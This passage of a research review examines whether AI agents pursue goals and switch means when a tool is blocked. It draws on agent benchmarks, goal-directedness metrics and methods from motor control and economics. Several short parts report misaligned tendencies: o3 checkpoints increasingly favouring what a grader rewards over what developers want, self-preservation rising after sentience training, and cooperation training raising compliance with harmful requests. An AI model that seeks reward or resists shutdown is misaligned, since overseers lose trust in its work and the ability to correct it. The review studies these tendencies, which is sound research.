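The table lists each trait under the factor on which it loads most strongly. The pattern of loadings was very similar in all three models, with a congruence of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical proportions. In shuffled data, congruence rarely exceeded 0.58. The negative loadings on the second factor again have a simpler explanation than substitution, since a kind answer is unlikely to also be spiteful.

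Because the researchers created the differences between versions themselves, they can say more about causes than Petrova and Burden can. Trying to change one trait did change others, but many of these changes had little to do with the trait in question. For versions trained on sample answers, the average effect of training aimed at other traits predicted the effect of training aimed at a given trait with a rank correlation of 0.58. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shared change was largely a return toward the base model from which its developer had made it.

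Drift may also have contributed to the factors. Before the factor analysis, the researchers subtracted the average change for each method, which removes drift that all the versions share but not differences in how far each version drifted. If some versions lost more of their original training than others, the traits shaped by that training would still be correlated across versions.

Self-preservation again had almost no relation to the factors: its largest average loading was −0.07. Yet it rose by an average of 1.10 standard deviations when the researchers trained the models to claim that they were sentient. A behaviour with a loading near zero can therefore still change, and can still be connected to something else.

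The experiments are also evidence against a simple general alignment factor, because training for one desirable trait sometimes made another behaviour worse. For example, training for cooperation increased the models' compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 standard deviations.

Hunter and colleagues also looked for the factors in a model's internal activity, using an earlier set of traits and an earlier Qwen model. They measured how training for each trait shifted that activity. Training for traits that were opposites in behaviour didn't produce opposite shifts, and only one of the six factors from that earlier analysis appeared internally more clearly than chance would predict. A factor in behaviour may therefore have no single counterpart inside the model.

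### Records of agents at work

The studies so far mostly score what models write. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* uses records of agents working on tasks that can often be done in several ways, such as programming, research and office work. It covers 27,803 records from 80 models.

A language model labelled each step as planning, reasoning, executing, evaluating or one of six other kinds of activity. The researchers used these labels to calculate how often each kind occurred, which kinds occurred together, which followed which, and when they happened in the task. They also measured how often agents used various categories of words. Of 318 features, 79 were stable enough to keep.

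The word features produced four factors, including the "Responsible" and "Talkative" factors described earlier. The activity features produced two. "Planful" agents state what they will do next and return to planning after checking a result, and "Deliberate" agents analyse what they have seen before acting. Both factors reappeared whichever of the 12 task types the researchers left out. This supports the paper's claim that models have stable working styles.

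But the features don't record what an agent is trying to achieve or the means it uses. A research assistant that retries database A after an error and one that switches to database B are both labelled "executing". The labels are also rough. When a human labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the language model was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was slightly below chance for evaluation and reflection, the activities in which an agent might notice that a means has failed.

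The method also tends to discard evidence of substitution. The researchers subtracted the average effect of each task and of each harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. This makes models easier to compare, but removes the average effect of having more or fewer means available. They then kept only the features on which models differed in similar ways across tasks. They would probably have dropped a feature that measures a backup agents use only when their usual means fails, much as questionnaire designers tend to drop items that describe how only some people express a motive.

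Yet the records do contain accidental blocks. In one, three agents are working on the same programming task when a step fails because the computer has no compiler. The paper uses this failure to illustrate the agents' different styles. One could also check whether each agent found another way to finish the task, and whether the same agents tended to do so after other failures.

### What the tests offered and what they blocked

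| Study | Several means to one end? | Did the researchers block a means? | Could a factor be a response style? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | In some scenarios, but the scores don't separate them | No | Yes, at least partly |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | No, the benchmarks score single answers | No | Yes, especially refusal strictness |
| Hunter and colleagues | No, the judge rates single answers | No | Yes |
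| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Often, but the features don't identify them | No, though some failures did so by accident | Yes, especially the four word-use factors |

Petrova and Burden's scenarios allow a model to pursue the same goal by different means. A model with the goal of pleasing the business owner could praise the projections or leave out the loss on each customer. The judge should give a low score in either case, so the score reflects the result rather than the means. The user's growing pressure makes honesty harder, but it doesn't block one way of pleasing the user while leaving another open.

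The high share of positive correlations therefore isn't evidence against substitution. "Deception" and "lying by omission" could be two means of misleading someone, but the researchers scored them in separate scenarios. Misleading a user by omission in one conversation doesn't remove a model's reason to lie in another. Even a model that switched between the two could score badly on both, so the scores could still correlate positively. To detect the switching, a researcher would have to prevent one form of deception and see whether the other became more common.

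Changing an agent's situation can reveal more about what its behaviour depends on than a factor analysis of average scores. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the environment across 11 test settings and measured how each affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two groups explained about the same amount of the behaviour. Finding out whether an agent will switch to another means, however, requires experiments that block its tools.

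## Do AI agents switch means when a route is blocked?

AI agents often switch to another tool when one fails, but in tests up to mid-2026 they also often failed to find or use the alternative. They did best when the failure produced an error message and the workaround was short. Unlike the factor studies, these tests offer several means to one end and block some of them. All the blocks are ordinary faults, such as a tool that stops working.

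Before these tests were run, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that if programmers rule out one way for an AI to reach its goal, it will tend to choose the most similar way that they haven't ruled out. He called this the "nearest unblocked strategy".

### Disabling the first tool

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, gave language-model agents 830 questions about databases, along with 4,450 functions that each look up one kind of information. An agent can't see all the functions at once, so it describes what it needs to a search tool, which returns the closest matches.

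Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. For example, to find the employees who earn more than average, an agent might call a single function that lists them, or get the average salary from one function and pass it to another that lists everyone above a given salary. The researchers disable the first function the agent tries and leave another solution available. The agent gets a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

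| Model | Accuracy with all functions working | Accuracy with the first function disabled | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 55% |

The accuracy the models kept is better evidence of whether agents switch at all than the loss Wang and colleagues stress. An agent that only repeated its first call would get almost nothing right, so even Llama 3.1 must have switched successfully in many cases. The functions were new to the models, so they can't have practised a particular backup. But the error message told them to try a different function, and an agent might do so because it follows instructions in error messages, whether or not it is pursuing the answer.

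In most failed attempts (53% to 66%, depending on the model), the agent's search for a backup never returned the right function. In another 12% to 26%, the search returned it but the agent never used it. Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy fell in much the same way when a function failed.

The researchers also gave two of the models problems with no solution, to see whether they would stop. Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep trying until it ran out of turns. Yet when a solution did exist, Qwen 2.5 had kept a smaller share of its accuracy than Llama 3.3. Persistence is evidently not the same as successful switching, so a researcher who counted only attempts would rank these two models in the wrong order.

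These results describe AI agents as of 2025. They don't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, because testing them in detail cost too much.

### Price changes and silent failures

In *CostBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to plan parts of a trip as cheaply as possible. Each step has its own tool and price. Combined tools carry out several steps at once, for roughly the total price of the separate tools. An agent can therefore reach the same result by many routes and must compare their prices to find the cheapest.

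The main score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent makes exactly the calls on the cheapest route. When nothing changed during the task, GPT-5 scored 95.52% on five-step tasks and 74.79% on eight-step tasks. The researchers then tested four kinds of change partway through a task. The third column shows how much the new cheapest route differed from the old one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

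| Change | Does a message announce it? | Change in the cheapest route | Effect on the main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a tool | Yes | 0.54 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 5% to 10% |
| Change the prices | No | 0.38 | GPT-5 lost about 20 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 |
| Change the user's preferences | Yes | 0.30 | Every model lost some accuracy |
| Remove some combined tools | No | 0.21 | No consistent effect |

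An agent with the goal should consider a substitute when a tool is blocked, whether by a ban or by removal, or when its price rises. A change in the user's preferences alters the goal itself. Removing combined tools may have done little harm because it left the agent with fewer routes to compare.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped much better with bans than with new prices, even though bans changed the cheapest route more. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because a message announces a ban, whereas the agent has to notice a price change itself. New prices also force the agent to compare all the routes again, which may explain some of the difference.

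In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5's score fell to 34.91%. It may still have finished some of the other tasks, because an agent that switches to a slightly more expensive route and finishes the job counts as a miss. The score therefore measures whether the agent chose the best substitute, not whether it substituted at all. Even without changes, GPT-4o took the cheapest route in only 13.65% of tasks but got the right answer in 90.29%.

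In June 2026, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, published a harder test with 327 shopping queries and 1,665 tools. To find out about a refund, an agent may first have to discover the order number, and to get that it may need some other fact. Every query takes at least five calls. The researchers block a route by replacing some of its tools with faulty ones, and they always leave at least one complete route open. The faulty tools are of three kinds:

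- **Explicit failures** return an error message.
- **Silent failures** return a useless value with no warning, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- **Misleading tools** do a related but different job, such as looking up the status of the order instead of the refund.

GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the queries correctly with no blocking, about 30% with only one route left, and 11.36% when that route was the longest available. By contrast, in *Hell or High Water*, where no question took more than three steps, the number of calls in the backup route made no difference.

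Silent failures did the most harm to every model in the comparison. After a silent failure, agents used the false value in a later call 42.2% of the time, but they never did this with an error message. Misleading tools made up at most 3% of the faulty tools that agents called.

The silent failures are a useful test for fallback habits because no error message triggers the fallback. To recover, an agent has to check whether it got the result it needed. Agents that passed on a false value evidently didn't check well enough, at least for that step.

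Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest when no route was blocked, at 77.06%. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and those may recover more often.

### One switch, step by step

Averages like these don't show what an agent does at the moment a tool fails. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, describe one case in detail. They tested 12 models on 250 tasks with real tools, and ran each task once with only the tools it required and again with more than 220 tools available. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 did the following:

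1. It started on the expected route, which was to call a tool named "validate" and then one named "filter".
2. One of the inputs had to be a true-or-false value, but the model supplied text.
3. The tool returned an authorisation error.
4. With only the required tools available, the model gave up.
5. With the larger set, it made the same mistake and got the same error, but then switched to another tool, "fetch", and completed the task.

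The same model made the same mistake in both runs, but it had another tool available only in the second, so the first run alone couldn't show whether it would switch tools.

However, the expected route was still open. The model could have corrected its input and carried on, so it switched in response to its own error, and this is only one example. Three of the 12 models did better overall with the larger set of tools, which Lei and colleagues take as a sign that these models were finding new routes. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of them, but its success rate rose only from 62.3% to 62.4%. A version of Qwen3 had the clearest gain, from 44.8% to 53.2%. Overall success rates don't show how much of a gain came from switching after a failure.

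### A grid with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a simpler setting, in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moves one square at a time toward a goal on a grid. The researchers mirrored the grids, rotated them, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. Each change left the task equally difficult but required different moves. None made a statistically significant difference to performance, so the model can't have been relying on a fixed sequence of moves or a general preference for going right. Macfarlane's rats passed a similar test when they waded through a maze they had learned by swimming.

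None of these changes blocks a route while the agent is on it, though the grids with a locked door come closer. As described earlier, the model always fetched the key when it needed one, but it also went for keys when there was no door to open. In grids without a door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went toward the key. However, only about 3% of its moves were inefficient, and some of those would have gone toward the key by chance.

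Another grid gives better evidence. It has two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of about a hundred runs. We would expect about half if it had no reason to prefer either path. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two paths are interchangeable means, and something other than the goal influenced the choice between them. If the researchers are right that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, then an assigned goal determined its destination and an association from training influenced its route. This resembles the mixed control that Hommel describes. The researchers never closed the path with the key, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would then have taken the other path.

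### Lack of a goal or lack of skill?

An agent can have a goal and still fail to switch, and in these tests the main reason is probably lack of skill. In a simpler version of *Hell or High Water*, the agent could see all the functions it needed, so it didn't have to search. Qwen 2.5 lost very little accuracy after a failure when it saw only the three relevant functions, but its accuracy after a failure was below 40% when about 80 others were mixed in. The model was presumably pursuing the answer equally hard in both cases, so the difference suggests that it had trouble picking out a backup from the longer list.

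In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues tested a more direct sign of weak motivation, which is giving up. In 80.6% of its failures under blocking, GPT-5.4 said that it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told that every task had a solution. But most models improved by less than 5 percentage points when the researchers told them to keep exploring each time they stopped with a wrong answer, up to five times per task.

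In failed attempts with blocking, the agent had already come across a tool that would have moved it forward before 71.1% of its unhelpful calls. Without blocking, the figure was 78.0%. Choosing badly among known tools was therefore a general weakness that blocking exposed, and not all the failures under blocking should be attributed to an inability to switch.

Some agents behave as the habit account predicts. Most language models produce words one after another, but diffusion language models produce many in parallel. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four diffusion models with two ordinary models of similar size on simulated household, science and navigation tasks. The diffusion models were much more likely to get stuck in a "retry loop", repeating one action at least three times in a row. They completed between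 2.0% and 7.5% of the tasks on average, compared with 31.8% and 45.0% for the ordinary models.

The habit assistant also repeats an action that has stopped working when database A goes down. But Lu and colleagues think the diffusion models do this because parallel generation makes it harder for a model to base each step on the one before. The diffusion models also often failed to write tool calls in the correct format. An agent that can't use the information that its action has failed will seem to act from habit, whatever its goal.

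Third, the agent may be mistaken about its situation. The grid-world researchers trained a small program to reconstruct, from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, the model's beliefs about where it, the walls and the goal were. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. This suggests that many of the errors came from false beliefs, though some of these moves could have fit the reconstructed grid by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead closer to a goal.

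### Measuring how much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate goals from skill with a formula. They define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

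An agent that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly. One that does no better than chance scores 0.

The difficulty is finding out what full use of its ability would achieve. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. The researchers proceed in three steps:

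1. They ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Its average tower is the result with full use of the model's ability.
3. They compare this with the towers the model actually builds.

Suppose random pairs of blocks give an average tower of 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 17 cm and the model reaches 16.5 cm. The model's score is then (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

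Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what it could have built.

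The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This supports the view that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

The same formula could apply to a blocked tool. Suppose an agent recovers from 40% of tool failures and a random agent from none. If the agent can find and use the backup in 50% of cases when given only that task, its score is 0.8, and most of its failures to recover are due to lack of skill. If it can do so in 95% of cases, its score is only 0.42, and it leaves much of its ability unused. None of the tool benchmarks above tested the backup separately.

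A low score still doesn't prove that a model's goal is weak. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may be able to do each part of a task without seeing how the parts fit together. It may also have learned in training to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and the low score would then reflect a conflict between that goal and measuring a block twenty times.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

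Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure that rates an agent as more goal-directed the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues the goal as well as possible. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains a black hole instead of cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it runs, so random running looks the same as perfect pursuit.

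They accept that comparing an agent with its own abilities could in theory deal with such cases. In the formula above, the random result and the best possible result would be equal for this mouse. The calculation would be zero divided by zero, so the mouse would get no score, which seems right.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. Adding one more condition to any of these gives a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. They conclude that a score describes how well a researcher's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

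*CostBench* reports that GPT-4o completed the task about 90% of the time, but completed it at the lowest possible cost only about 14% of the time. That is barely better than a simple rule that always picks the step that looks cheapest (11%). Researchers told the models to minimise cost, so the stricter standard is fair, but the same records could lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-4o depending on which goal is assumed.

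However, some results of these experiments don't depend on how we describe the agent's goal. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 called "fetch" after the error. Researchers can distinguish between two descriptions by offering the agent an option that satisfies only one of them, such as a different piece of cheese. They can never rule out every refinement of a goal, but they need only test those that would lead to different behaviour in the situations they care about. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

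### Assigned tasks and goals acquired in training

In all the experiments so far, someone gave the agent its goal in the instructions. An agent that tries three tools to find the status of a refund has no lasting interest in refunds, and will look for something else when the next user asks. Its switching shows how it pursues an assigned task, but not why it takes on such tasks. It might have a lasting goal of helping its users, or of earning high marks from whatever grades its work, and either goal would make it try another tool when one fails.

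Training can easily produce the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A similar ambiguity arises when language models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model whose goal is to please the grader will behave just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

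Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these goals by changing what models believed. They trained each model further on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then observed whether its behaviour changed to match. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of a programming loop that can be written in two ways. If a model learns that the grader prefers the more compact way and starts writing loops like that, it might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users prefer compact loops.

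The researchers therefore taught each model that the grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. They counted how often the model satisfied each preference. The test question didn't have to mention these preferences, because the model had already learned them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. More reinforcement learning seems to have made the model care more about what its grader wanted. Later versions might have been better at remembering the documents and acting on them, but this alone wouldn't explain the result, because the documents described the wishes of both sides.

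This is stronger evidence of an acquired goal than success on an assigned task. Both ways of writing a loop remained available, and only the model's beliefs about who wanted which one had changed. A habit of writing loops one way should have survived that change. The result also meets the belief criterion for a goal, since the model's behavior depended on what it thought would satisfy the grader. But it isn't evidence of means substitution, because the researchers didn't block one way of satisfying the grader to see whether the model would find another.

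## How can means substitution be measured directly?

To measure substitution directly, a researcher has to block one means and measure how much of the lost activity reappears in the others. Movement scientists instead record many attempts at a task and check whether variations in the means cancel out. Control theorists disturb the supposed end and see whether the agent restores it. Both methods help identify what an agent is trying to achieve, but they don't measure substitution directly because neither takes a means away.

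### Two fingers and a fixed total

Suppose a person has to press two sensors, one with each index finger, with a total force of 20 newtons. In three trials, the fingers produce 8 and 12 newtons, then 10 and 10, then 12 and 8. Each finger's force varies by up to 4 newtons, but the total stays at 20. On a graph with one finger's force on each axis, the trials fall on the straight line of all combinations that add up to 20.

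Scholz and Schöner (1999), in *The uncontrolled manifold concept*, built a method on this pattern. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all combinations that give the same result, which here is the line. If the nervous system controls the total, it should correct deviations that take the forces off the line and tolerate those that only move them along it. Researchers therefore compare two variances, where F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> are the forces of the two fingers:

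V<sub>along</sub> = variance of (F<sub>1</sub> − F<sub>2</sub>) ÷ √2  
V<sub>across</sub> = variance of (F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub>) ÷ √2

A common summary is the synergy index:

index = (V<sub>along</sub> − V<sub>across</sub>) ÷ (V<sub>along</sub> + V<sub>across</sub>)

In the three trials above, V<sub>along</sub> is 8 and V<sub>across</sub> is 0, so the index is 1. If the forces had been 8 and 8, 10 and 10, and 12 and 12, the index would have been −1. Fingers that vary equally and independently give an index of 0. If the person has to produce a different total, the line moves. According to *Understanding and Synergy*, the cloud of trials should move with it and keep its shape.

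With more than two means, researchers divide each variance by the number of independent directions it covers. When every research assistant stops at twelve papers, the two preference components each have a variance of 1.5 and the total has a variance of 0, so the index is again 1. This method starts from the total, which a factor analyst would discard.

For two fingers that vary equally, the index is the correlation between them with its sign reversed, so the method finds nothing in the records that a correlation would miss. It does add a hypothesis about which quantity the person is holding steady, and a way to score that hypothesis. But it has the same limitation as other passive data, since the dice-rolling routine described earlier would get an index of 1.

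The index also depends on whose records are included. Movement scientists usually analyse repeated trials by one person with one target. Pooling records from two hundred assistants whose totals differ widely, as in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 6.9, gives an index of −0.6, even if each assistant keeps exactly to its own total.

### An experiment with two hands

In *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production*, De, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 14 people press on sensors with the index and middle fingers of both hands. The target was 20% of their maximum force in total, or 10% from each hand. In one condition, a cursor showed only the total. In another, two cursors showed each hand's force but not the total. In a third, people saw all three cursors. Each condition had 24 trials of ten seconds.

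When people saw only the total, one hand pressed harder in trials where the other pressed more softly. The index, transformed to make it easier to analyse, averaged 1.75, which means the variance along the line was about 33 times the variance across it. When people saw only the separate hands, the two variances were about equal and the index for the total was close to zero.

The total must have stayed fairly steady in that condition too, because people were keeping each hand near 10%, but neither hand made up for the other's errors. In the same way, three very regular routines would produce a steady number of papers. A steady total is therefore weaker evidence of a goal than a total that is steadier than it would be if the means varied independently.

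De and colleagues also recorded single one-minute trials, with the total on the screen, and compared forces at one-second intervals. The variance along the line was only about five times the variance across it. They explain the difference by two sources of variation. From one trial to the next, a person may divide the work between the hands differently. Within a trial, one hand compensates for the other as the forces drift. The second process is more like substitution, so the factor of 33 probably overstates how much substitution occurred.

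### Does the choice of coordinates decide the result?

Sternad, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis*, showed that the same movements can look skilled or unskilled depending on how a researcher describes them. They simulated 500 attempts to point at a line with an arm that moves only at the shoulder and elbow. They made the hand's errors equally large in every direction, so the simulated person wasn't favouring harmless errors over harmful ones.

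They then described each attempt by two angles, one for the upper arm and one for the forearm. They measured the forearm's angle in two common ways, either from a fixed line through the shoulders or from the upper arm, and kept the upper arm's angle the same in both. With the fixed line, the variance that didn't affect the result was 101.6% of the variance that did, which suggests no control. With the upper arm as the reference, it was 227.0%, which would normally count as good evidence of control.

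Changing a unit can have the same effect. Suppose the forces of two fingers vary independently and by the same number of newtons, so the index is 0, and the second finger is half as strong as the first. If each force is instead recorded as a percentage of that finger's maximum, the second finger's variation becomes twice the first's, the line of equal totals has a different slope, and the index becomes 0.36, even though the fingers still don't compensate for each other.

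Sternad and colleagues argue that researchers can't just use the natural units, because nobody knows which units the nervous system uses, and it might well scale each joint by its range of motion. They suggest judging movements by their results instead, such as the error at the target in millimetres. Two of the three measures they tried gave the same result for both sets of angles. The third, which measures how the joints vary together and is the closest to substitution, was 0.08 mm with one set and 4.25 mm with the other.

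Campolo, Widjaja and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Accuracy in Pointing with Redundant Hand-held Tools*, developed a version of the method that doesn't depend on coordinates, but only for tools such as pens and scalpels. *Assessing running stability*, a 2026 review of research on running, still lists dependence on coordinates as a limitation.

The objection is less serious for the research assistant, because papers from databases A and B are interchangeable and we can count them in the same unit. It would be serious again if someone instead recorded the minutes or dollars spent on each database.

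### Disturbing the end

William Powers, the engineer who devised the cursor task described earlier, proposed a more active method called the test for the controlled variable. A researcher carries it out in four steps:

1. Guess which quantity the agent is keeping at some level.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that quantity if the agent did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance and see how far the quantity actually moves.
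4. If it moves much less than expected, check that the agent's own actions are the reason. If it moves as far as expected, try another guess.

Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, gives the example of a man carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room. He is getting tired, and that could be his goal. If so, he should refuse an offer to carry it for him. If he wants the sofa in the living room, he should accept the offer, but object if someone starts carrying it back to the truck.

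Yin also describes an experiment with six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food pellets. As the average number of presses needed per pellet rose from 5 to 10 and then to 20, the rats pressed faster, and the number of pellets they earned per minute stayed roughly the same. If they had pressed at a constant rate, they would have ended up earning a quarter as much food. Yin concludes that they were controlling the rate of food.

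The simplest disturbance for the research assistant is to delete five papers from the user's folder. The goal assistant should notice and fetch them again, while the habit assistant should do nothing until the next list arrives. A second useful disturbance is to add papers, because an assistant that keeps the folder complete should then fetch fewer.

The test can miss a goal if the disturbance is too strong for the agent to resist. Yin remarks that in a hurricane a pigeon may move much like a rock of the same weight. The rats, too, would fail to keep up if each pellet took enough presses. The test can also suggest a goal where there is none, because some things resist a push without controlling anything. A pendulum returns to the middle using only the energy the push gave it, whereas an animal resists with energy from its food.

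Passing the test doesn't require a complex mind, either. Yin cites a study in which researchers disconnected frogs' brains from their spinal cords. The frogs could still use a back leg to wipe an irritating chemical off a front leg, even when the front leg was in a new position.

The test also doesn't require the agent to use a second means. The rats maintained their food supply by pressing the same lever faster, and the goal assistant could replace all five deleted papers from A. The test can therefore show which goal an agent is pursuing, but not whether it would find another means of reaching it.

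### Which character is the person moving on purpose?

Richard Marken, a psychologist who developed Powers's ideas, has put several versions of the test online. *The Test for the Controlled Variable* is much like the three-cursor task described earlier, except that the user makes one of three characters dodge a stream of doughnuts.

To find the chosen character, this program correlates each character's movements with the disturbance to that character, rather than with the hand. Suppose the disturbances are independent and equally strong, and the user is only trying to hold one character still. The mouse then has to cancel the disturbance to that character, so the character hardly moves and the correlation is near zero. Every other character moves with its own disturbance plus the mouse's movements, which are unrelated to that disturbance, so the correlation between its position and its disturbance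 is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. The program picks the character with the lowest correlation. The user can then switch to another character and let the program find that one.

In another demonstration, *Detection of Intention*, three cars follow the same path as a red car, but only one is tailing it. The three look the same until the user changes the red car's path, and then only the tailing car changes course with it. Similarly, an observer can't identify Romeo's goal by watching him cross an open courtyard until something gets in his way.

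Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, tested how well people can infer a goal by watching. They showed a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen in one loop of a knotted pair of rubber bands. The person on the right moved his pen. The person on the left had secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot, which meant pulling in the opposite direction.

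None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out the instructions, and many thought the person on the left was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 26 of 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before worked them out. Telling people to watch the knot didn't help much. Five of 40 gave the right answer, compared with 4 of 39 who had to watch the pen.

The researchers also built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot in place. Its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones and traced almost the same picture. The researchers take this as strong evidence of the person's goal, but a model that mirrored the other pen would presumably have fitted about as well, since the task required mirroring. Replacing one rubber band with a stiffer one would show which explanation is right. Someone controlling the knot would move a different distance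 from the other person, while someone mirroring would still move the same distance and the knot would drift off the dot.

### The substitution fraction

Blocking a means gives a direct measure of substitution. The substitution fraction is the share of activity lost on the blocked means that reappears on the other means to the same end:

substitution fraction = rise on the other means ÷ fall on the blocked means

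With all three databases open, the goal assistant and the habit assistant both average 4 papers from each. The table uses the blocked-database predictions from earlier, plus an assistant that loses heart when A fails:

| Assistant | Papers from A, B and C with A blocked | Calculation | Substitution fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0, 6, 6 | (2 + 2) ÷ 4 | 1 |
| Half goal, half habit | 0, 5, 5 | (1 + 1) ÷ 4 | 0.5 |
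| Habits | 0, 4, 4 | (0 + 0) ÷ 4 | 0 |
| Discouraged | 0, 3, 3 | (−1 − 1) ÷ 4 | −0.5 |

Counting papers rather than queries matters because the habit assistant keeps sending four queries a month to A during the block. A count of queries would show no loss, so the calculation would divide by zero.

The fraction measures how much an agent substitutes, not why. An assistant that falls back to B or C out of habit also scores 1, and one that badly wants the papers but can't use the other databases scores 0.

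### What economists learned from vending machines

Economists use nearly the same measure to judge whether two products compete. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2018) defines the diversion ratio from one product to another as the fraction of customers leaving the first who switch to the second. In its made-up example, half of the people who give up on buying a Toyota Prius buy a Honda Civic, 20% buy a Tesla and 30% buy none of these cars. The diversion ratios to all the alternatives add up to the aggregate diversion, here 70%, which corresponds to a substitution fraction of 0.7.

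One way to estimate diversion between products is to study the effects of price changes. Another is to remove a product from sale. Conlon and Mortimer removed popular products, one at a time, from 66 snack machines in Chicago office buildings for two and a half to three weeks each.

Their results show that a simple before-and-after comparison can be badly wrong. While Snickers bars were missing, the machines sold an average of 5,358 snacks a week, compared with 4,892 in ordinary weeks. Removing a popular product can't have increased people's demand for snacks, so demand must have been higher for other reasons. That higher demand raised sales of many other products, so their estimated diversion ratios added up to far more than 100%.

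The researchers dealt with this in two main ways. They compared each week only with ordinary weeks in which total sales were at least as high, but not higher by more than the missing product would normally have sold. They also required that no diversion ratio be negative and that all of them, including the share of customers who bought nothing, add up to 100%. For Snickers, this changed the estimates a great deal:

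| What customers did instead | Weeks of data, added up over machines | Simple estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a Twix | 134 | 41.2% | 15.9% |
| Bought non-chocolate Nestlé sweets | 3 | 89.5% | 0.7% |
| Bought nothing from the machine | – | 47.5% | 23.1% |

The final estimates imply a substitution fraction of about 0.77. The figure for the Nestlé sweets was mostly noise because it was based on about ten lost Snickers sales.

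Conlon and Mortimer couldn't leave some machines in a building untouched for comparison, because customers might have walked to another floor to buy Snickers. A researcher testing an AI agent can avoid much of this trouble by running copies of the same assistant on the same requests at the same time and choosing at random which copies lose A.

Their work also suggests caution about the size of the change. A small price rise drives away only the customers who care most about price, but removing the product affects all its customers, and the two groups may turn to different products. In a separate analysis of demand, estimates based on price rises and on removals differed by about 6% on average for each product's closest substitute. Similarly, an assistant might react differently to a small fee for using A than to losing A.

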